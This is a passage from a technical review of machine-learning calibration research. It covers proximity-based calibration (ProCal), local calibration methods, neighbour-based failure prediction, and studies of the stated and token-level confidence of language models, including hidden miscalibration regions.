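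The one direct comparison by another group was unfavourable to ProCal. Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, ran ProCal using its authors' code. Their own method achieved much better ECE, and better PIECE for half of the models. They also object that reducing proximity bias is not guaranteed to improve calibration. This is true of the bias itself, since a model can be equally overconfident at every proximity. But ProCal does more than equalise errors, because it estimates accuracy at each confidence and proximity. A perfect estimate would bring both ECE and PIECE to zero.

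*CalArena* (Berta et al., 2026), a large benchmark, gives each method only the model's predicted probabilities and the labels. ProCal also needs the features, so the benchmark does not settle how well it works. The ProCal paper proves a theorem about Brier scores but does not report them in its experiments. The four measures it does report all rely on bins.

### When the average error rises

On ImageNet-Sketch, bin-mean-shift more than quadrupled the ECE of multi-isotonic regression. Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises in this experiment to cancellation in the original methods. (Their text names two variants of parameterized temperature scaling, but in their table ECE rises only for multi-isotonic regression.)

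Errors that cancel out can produce such a result. Suppose a model is overconfident by 4 points on the sparse half of the inputs and underconfident by 4 points on the dense half, all at the same confidence. Its ECE is 0 and its PIECE is 4. If a correction reduces the first error to 3 points and the second to 1, PIECE falls to 2, but ECE rises to 1 because the remaining errors no longer cancel out, even though the confidences are more accurate in both halves. The figures for ImageNet-Sketch fit this pattern. Before the correction, ECE is near zero and PIECE is large, and after it PIECE is much smaller.

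This defence works only if PIECE falls. Histogram binning on the ViT got worse on both PIECE and ECE, and the paper marks both changes as statistically significant. Isotonic regression on ImageNet-LT also got worse on both. Cancellation between sparse and dense regions cannot explain these failures, because PIECE prevents such cancellation. Even where the defence works, the rise in ECE is a problem for someone who uses only the average, such as a planner estimating how many of 10,000 predictions will be wrong.

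ECE can also mislead in the other direction. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) shows that ECE with fixed bins can misrank corrections that vary by region, even when the Brier score improves. Reporting the Brier score would therefore show which of ProCal's increases in ECE were harmful overall.

### Cost

ProCal adds little computing time. Xiong and colleagues ran a ViT on one Nvidia GTX 2080 Ti and measured 5.60 milliseconds per image without correction. Bin-mean-shift raised this to 5.70 milliseconds, about 2% more, and density-ratio calibration, the more reliable version, raised it to 6.29, about 12% more. The search for neighbours took only 0.04 milliseconds.

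Memory is a greater constraint, because the system must store the features of the held-out set while it is in use. In one experiment these took up 229 megabytes, which is minor on a server but could be too much for a small device.

### Position instead of density

ProCal uses how isolated an input is but ignores where it lies. An older approach looks at the neighbourhood itself. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, define the local calibration error of an input $x$ as

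$$\text{LCE}(x)=\left|\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,(s_i-c_i)}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}\right|.$$

The sum runs over inputs in the same confidence bin as $x$, where $s_i$ is the confidence and $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction was right. The kernel $k$ is a weight that shrinks with distance in a feature space, and the bandwidth controls how fast it shrinks. A very large bandwidth gives every input in the bin equal weight, while a very small one leaves only the nearest neighbour.

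For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best-calibrated confidence bin had an average error of 0.6 points but a mean local error of 4.1 points. Sampling noise explains some of the difference, since local averages use fewer images, but Luo and colleagues also found that inputs on which the model was overconfident or underconfident formed clusters.

Their correction, LoRe, sets the new confidence to the kernel-weighted accuracy of the neighbours in the same bin. When the bandwidth is very large, LoRe becomes histogram binning. On ImageNet, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.037 to 0.007, compared with 0.022 for temperature scaling. In a test that predicted whether neighbourhoods in the United States had high crime rates, the researchers measured the largest calibration gap in any confidence bin for any racial grouping. LoRe reduced this gap from 0.59 to 0.35 without using the groupings,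 while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.52.

Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, use the term proximity bias but reject density as the basis for a correction. They attribute the density approach to Perez-Lebel and colleagues, apparently by mistake, since the formula they criticise is ProCal's. In their toy example, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 in two separate, equally sparse regions, but the true frequency is 0.55 in one and 0.65 in the other. Density-ratio calibration pools the regions and, if they are of similar size, returns 0.6 again. Each region keeps its error of 5 points, which PIECE does not detect.

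Narrower bins, which Barbera and colleagues suggest could reduce the problem, would not help in their own example because the two regions have exactly the same confidence and density. Only information about where the inputs lie can separate the regions. The example shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

Their second objection is that ProCal corrects only the confidence in the predicted class. A doctor may also need the probability of a rarer stage of cancer that the model ranked second, which ProCal does not correct. They therefore call a model locally calibrated if its whole list of class probabilities stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the kernel-weighted class frequencies around every input. They prove that local calibration also limits proximity bias. With unlimited data, the class frequencies of dense and sparse inputs with the same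 scores can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. However, a model without proximity bias may still not be locally calibrated. In the toy example, the two regions have equal density, so there is no proximity bias between them, yet the model is not locally calibrated in either region.

The LoCal Nets method adds a small network with one hidden layer to a trained classifier. This network produces new class probabilities and new features. Training on the calibration data minimises a loss with two terms. The first measures how far the new probabilities are from the class frequencies among neighbours, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. The second is lower when the features place inputs of the same class near each other. After training, the network no longer needs to look up neighbours.

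Barbera and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, the 10-class CIFAR-10, and TissueMNIST, a medical image set with 8 classes. Dirichlet calibration, which recombines the scores of all classes, was the strongest competing method on ordinary calibration. The errors below are averaged over classes, so they are much smaller than Xiong and colleagues' figures and can't be compared with them.

| Dataset | Method | Local error | ECE | Accuracy |
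|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.0127 | 0.0072 | 88.4% |
| | Dirichlet calibration | 0.0099 | 0.0037 | 89.0% |
| | LoCal Nets | 0.0079 | 0.0048 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Temperature scaling | 0.0034 | 0.0024 | 67.0% |
| | Dirichlet calibration | 0.0027 | 0.0019 | 69.0% |
| | LoCal Nets | 0.0024 | 0.0018 | 68.8% |
| TissueMNIST | Temperature scaling | 0.0413 | 0.0196 | 60.3% |
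| | Dirichlet calibration | 0.0276 | 0.0062 | 61.7% |
| | LoCal Nets | 0.0144 | 0.0100 | 63.0% |

LoCal Nets had the lowest local error on all three datasets, but Dirichlet calibration had a lower ECE on two of them. The local measure is somewhat biased towards LoCal Nets, because the researchers computed it with the same kernel bandwidth they used to train LoCal Nets. They did not compare LoCal Nets with ProCal, so the experiments do not show that LoCal Nets would beat it, even on sparse inputs.

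### What two dimensions buy

ProCal needs far less data because it is coarse. Dividing each axis of the confidence-proximity plane into ten intervals gives 100 cells, so 25,000 held-out images leave an average of 250 per cell. A space of 50 features divided in the same way has $10^{50}$ cells, nearly all of them empty. Kernels avoid hard cell boundaries but still need enough labelled neighbours. Luo and colleagues prove that a sample size proportional to the number of features is enough to estimate the local error, but the constant of proportionality grows steeply as neighbourhoods become emptier. They compress 2,048 image features to 50 or fewer before measuring distances. Barbera and colleagues also compress to 50, and found that training collapsed when the bandwidth was too small.

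The difficulty is greatest for isolated inputs, which have few close neighbours. A local method must either rely on those few or widen the neighbourhood until it is no longer local. ProCal instead pools isolated inputs from across the feature space. This gives a stable estimate of the model's average overconfidence on them but ignores differences between them.

As a compromise, Lavi and colleagues group the held-out examples into a few clusters by their features, fit a correction for each cluster, and pull every correction towards a shared one so that small clusters do not overfit. A new input gets a weighted mix of these corrections, and the system has to store only the cluster centres. Such clusters could separate the two regions of the toy example. The method matched or improved on strong global corrections in Brier score. However, its gains were largest and most consistent on tabular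 data, whereas Xiong and colleagues tested ProCal on images and text.

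## From classifiers to the stated confidence of language models

ProCal reduces an input's neighbourhood to one number, its proximity. Four of the proximity paper's authors had already used more information about neighbourhoods for failure prediction, which means using a model's scores to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Only the ranking of the scores matters for this task, so scores that are always ten points too high do as well as calibrated ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, given here as a percentage, where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

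### Neighbours and failure prediction

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li et al., 2022) predicts failures from the classifier's probabilities and the labelled training examples near the input. For each class, the method finds the nearest training examples and converts each distance into a similarity with the same exponential that proximity uses. A small network, trained on held-out labels, combines these similarities with the probabilities into a trust score for each class. In the paper's illustration, a prediction with a confidence of 0.4 gets a trust score of 0.6.

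On tabular data, the method improved AUROC by an average of 2% over its competitors. Information from the classifier's probabilities and from the neighbours complemented each other. On Adult, a census dataset, the probabilities alone predicted failures better than the neighbours alone, and combining the two worked best.

Unlike proximity, this method uses the neighbours' labels. An input in a crowded region full of examples from another class has high proximity, but its neighbours' labels are a strong reason to distrust the prediction. But with 1,000 classes and ten neighbours per class, the layer that processes the similarities has 10 million weights, far too many to estimate reliably from the 25,000 held-out ImageNet images without strong constraints, whereas proximity adds only one number per input.

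Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, looked for evidence outside the classifier, because the internal states of an overconfident network may be unreliable. They compared the classifier with a foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. They compared each input's neighbours in the two networks, because the features are not directly comparable and can differ in number and orientation even when they encode the same information.

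They take the $k$ training images nearest to the input in the classifier's feature space and look up their ranks $r_1,\dots,r_k$ in the foundation model's list of nearest images. The agreement score is

$$A(x)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/\log(1+r_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/\log(1+j)}.$$

The score $A(x)$ is 0.86 if the classifier's three nearest images rank first, third and seventh for the foundation model, and 1 if they rank first, second and third. It sets a separate temperature for each input, $\tau(x)=t+t_s A(x)$, with the two constants fitted on held-out data. Accuracy rose with agreement, so $t_s$ is presumably negative, which would give inputs with little agreement a higher temperature and lower confidence.

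For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, agreement with two foundation models raised AUROC from 93.8 under ordinary temperature scaling to 98.1, and from 78.1 to 92.8 on artificially corrupted versions of the same images. The gains on ImageNet were much smaller, from 86.35 to 86.39 for a convolutional network and from 86.4 to 87.4 for a Vision Transformer. Images with low agreement often showed several objects, so some failures may come from ImageNet's labelling.

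### What carried over and what could not

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) studies large language models (LLMs). It appeared in June 2023, the same month as the proximity paper, so the two projects overlapped. The language-model paper cites the proximity paper once, in an appendix, as one of three sources for the claim that neural networks are often overconfident, but it does not use proximity, PIECE or ProCal. It cites *Birds of a Feather* for its method of evaluation, which measures both calibration and failure prediction.

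A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 correctly answered 93.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, but because the confidence figures were all the same, they couldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

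ECE can improve while AUROC gets worse, as happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 80% and reduced its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC fell from 65 to 55. ECE improved because accuracy rose towards the model's stated confidence, which had stayed high.

ProCal could not be applied directly to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It needs the network's internal features, labelled held-out examples and a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of classes. These models returned only text, and an open question has no list of possible answers. A labelled set drawn from one benchmark would also poorly represent the range of questions people ask a chatbot.

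ProCal could still be adapted despite these obstacles. Its formula needs only a confidence and a proximity for each question, and a record of whether the answer was right. A separate text encoder could supply the features for computing proximity, much as CLIP supplied a second set of features for the images. But proximity would then measure how close a question is to others in the encoder's feature space, which may differ from how familiar the question is to the language model.

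### Asking for a number

Xiong and colleagues instead asked the models to give a confidence figure with each answer. Earlier work had fine-tuned a model to do this, but their approach needed only prompts. They prompted for a confidence, sampled several answers, and combined them.

With the simplest prompt, the model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. With other prompts, it reasons first, gives several guesses with a probability for each, or judges a proposed answer in a separate chat. In one version, the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the overall confidence is the product of these, so five steps at 95% give 77%.

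To obtain several answers, one can repeat the same prompt with some randomness, paraphrase the question, or add a misleading hint. The idea behind the hint is that a model is more likely to abandon an answer it is unsure of. The researchers usually drew five answers and combined them in one of three ways:

- **Consistency** is the share of samples that match the answer. If three of five samples give 35, the confidence in 35 is 0.6.
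- **Weighted consistency** counts each sample by its stated confidence. If the three samples that give 35 state 90%, 80% and 100%, and the other two state 60% and 70%, the confidence in 35 is 270/400, or 0.675.
- **Pair-Rank** uses lists of guesses and finds the probabilities that best explain their order. If there are only two candidates and one comes first in four of five lists, it gets a probability of 0.8.

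The study covered five models and eight datasets on arithmetic, common sense, dates and counting, law, and business ethics. With the simplest prompt, the averages in hundredths were:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 43.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.7 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

These figures are for models of 2023. Most of the stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, whether or not the answer was right. If a model's stated confidence is always about 90%, its ECE is roughly 90 minus its percentage accuracy, so much of the fall in ECE from GPT-3 to GPT-4 probably comes from better answers. AUROC, which measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved less.

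Sampling helped more. The next table compares the AUROC of GPT-3.5's stated confidence with that of consistency among five samples, both with step-by-step reasoning:

| Dataset | One stated confidence | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 54.8 | 92.7 |
| Business ethics | 56.0 | 79.0 |
| Date understanding | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Professional law | 52.2 | 65.6 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 59.8 | 60.8 |

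The average rose from about 56 to 73, so the large gain on GSM8K is not typical. A likely reason is that wrong calculations produce many different numbers, while StrategyQA's questions have yes-or-no answers. A model can easily repeat the same wrong yes or no five times, and measuring confidence by consistency then gives that answer high confidence.

No method was reliably best. Pair-Rank gave the best calibration for GPT-4, but the ECE of 0.028 highlighted in the paper's discussion comes from a single dataset, on sports. The average over six datasets was 0.069, and the average AUROC was still only 67.6. Weighted consistency had the highest AUROC on five of the six datasets but scored 41.0 on GSM8K, which is worse than chance.

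Access to a model's internal probabilities would not have solved the problem either. For GPT-3, the researchers could see the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) it produced, and they tested these probabilities as an alternative to stated confidence. Token probabilities did only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 for stated confidence. They measure how likely a wording is, which can be high even when the sentence is false.

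### Cheaper estimates and fairer tests

Xiong began an internship at Apple in June 2024 and continued this work with researchers there. In *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2024), Xiong, Santilli and colleagues tested whether drawing five to ten answers to every question is worth the extra computation. They compared methods on six datasets and six models with two prompting strategies. In more than 65% of these settings, methods that sample several answers improved AUROC by at most 2 points over methods that need only one.

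This seems to contradict the 17-point average gain of 2023 because the comparisons used different baselines. The earlier baseline was the model's stated confidence, which barely varied. Single-answer methods usually use token probabilities, which are a stronger starting point. The pattern across tasks also changed. Sampling had a clear advantage only on questions that test knowledge, while probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) did well mainly on mathematics and truthfulness. Scores from different methods were only moderately correlated, which suggests they capture different signals. A simple combination of features from a single answer matched or beat the best existing methods.

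All such comparisons depend on knowing which answers are right. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, but researchers often judge free-text answers by an automatic measure of their similarity to a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025), which Xiong also co-authored, found that these measures can favour some methods unfairly.

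Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris". ROUGE-L F1, a common measure, combines the share of the reference that appears in the reply with the share of the reply that matches the reference. Here those shares are 1 and 1/6, so the score is 0.29. Under the usual threshold of 0.5, the reply counts as wrong.

Now suppose a method computes confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the words, and each word has a probability of 0.9. The one-word answer gets a confidence of 0.9 and the six-word answer gets 0.53. The length of the longer answer lowered both the confidence and the verdict, yet the method appears to have detected an error.

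Santilli and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If mistakes in judging correctness are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, they add noise without favouring any method. If the same factor influences both the mistakes and the scores, the ranking of methods becomes biased, and collecting more data does not remove the bias. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of judging correctness, on four datasets and four models. Changing only the way of judging correctness changed the ranking. Answer length, which is not a measure of uncertainty, was competitive when correctness was judged by text similarity but came last when another language model judged the answers.

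Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and their ratings agreed best with those of language-model judges. Santilli and colleagues recommend using such judges but checking them against human ratings for each new task. They also warn that using one model both to judge correctness and to estimate uncertainty could create a new shared bias. The 2023 results on stated confidence are less exposed to the length problem because the answers were mostly single numbers or option letters.

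Later work also moved from prompting to training. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains language models to express their confidence in words. Xiong wrote it with Yibo Li, Jiaying Wu and Bryan Hooi. Wu and Hooi also co-wrote the proximity paper.

### Hidden regions of miscalibration

None of these studies tested whether a language model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others at the same confidence, which is the proximity paper's central question. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, May 2026) tested this on twelve models of 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. Three of its four benchmarks were multiple-choice tests: MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover many subjects, and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the task is to predict which of two replies a person preferred. Confidence here means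 the probability a model assigns to an answer letter, not a number it states.

They define the miscalibration at an input $x$ as

$$\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y-f(X)\mid X=x],$$

where $f$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (For HH-RLHF, $f$ is the probability that the first reply is the preferred one, and $Y$ is 1 if it was.) A value of −0.1 means that the model is overconfident by 10 points. To estimate it, they average the errors $Y-f$ of nearby examples, giving closer ones more weight, much as Luo and colleagues did for image classifiers.

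Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method differs from both Luo's method and ProCal mainly in how it defines nearness. They train a small network to rearrange the language model's features so that examples with similar calibration errors lie close together. Training maximises the average squared value of the estimated $\delta$. If a neighbourhood mixes examples on which the model is 20 points overconfident with an equal number on which it is 20 points underconfident, the errors cancel and contribute nothing. Once the network moves the two groups into separate neighbourhoods, each neighbourhood contributes $0.2^2=0.04$.

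Taken to the extreme, this objective would put every example in its own neighbourhood, where the "average" error is just the noise of a single answer. A penalty on small neighbourhoods prevents this, and the researchers choose the remaining settings by the Brier score on separate data.

The proximity method reverses this order. It first fixes the distances without using the errors, then tests whether errors differ between sparse and dense regions. The learned geometry can capture patterns unrelated to density, but it needs more labelled data and its regions are harder to interpret. In one example from MMLU-Pro, the learned regions did not simply follow school subjects.

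The study found hidden regions in many, but not all, combinations of model and benchmark. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. Thirteen of these 18 involved HH-RLHF or MMLU. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the excess was 0.13, and the worst region contained about 36% of the test examples. Other combinations, such as all three Qwen models on MedMCQA, showed almost no excess.

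A search for bad regions will find some by chance, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels for six combinations. The excess was larger with the real labels in all six. But shuffled labels still produced an average excess of 0.063 for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, about half the real figure. Noise alone can therefore exceed the 0.06 threshold, and some of the weaker findings among the 18 may not be real.

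The estimated $\delta$ can also correct confidence. If $\delta$ is negative, the method multiplies the confidence by $1-\tanh(\alpha|\delta|)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant fitted on held-out data. With $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=-0.2$, a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.64. A matching formula moves underconfident scores towards 1, and both formulas keep the result between 0 and 1.

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration over all the data, but they were less consistent within the discovered regions and often made well-calibrated examples worse. The local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without this harm. The comparison somewhat favours the local correction, because the same estimate of $\delta$ defines the regions and supplies the correction. The improvement is still real, since the researchers measured it on examples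 they had not used for fitting.

The models in this study are base models, which were trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them partly because their confidences cover a wider range and partly because earlier studies found that instruction tuning, training on human preferences and step-by-step reasoning can all damage calibration. The results therefore do not show how well assistants are calibrated, or whether the confidence that assistants state has the same hidden regions. In several model families the variation between inputs grew with model size, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models too.

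The study also does not establish that sparse regions are the poorly calibrated ones, because it does not measure density. The worst regions in the 18 combinations held 41% of the test examples on average, so they are not small groups of outliers, but they could still be roughly the sparsest two-fifths of the inputs. The models are also underconfident in some of the regions. However, the penalty on small neighbourhoods steers the method away from isolated examples, so even though the method does not single them out, the models may still be poorly calibrated on them.

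When the researchers averaged errors over neighbours in the language model's original feature space, which is closer to the features that proximity uses, they mostly found the same mild overconfidence everywhere. The worst region was worse than the overall average in 58% of the combinations, compared with 80% for the learned geometry. Distance in the original features carries some information about calibration but misses much of the variation. This limits what corrections based on those distances alone, including ProCal, could be expected to repair in these models.
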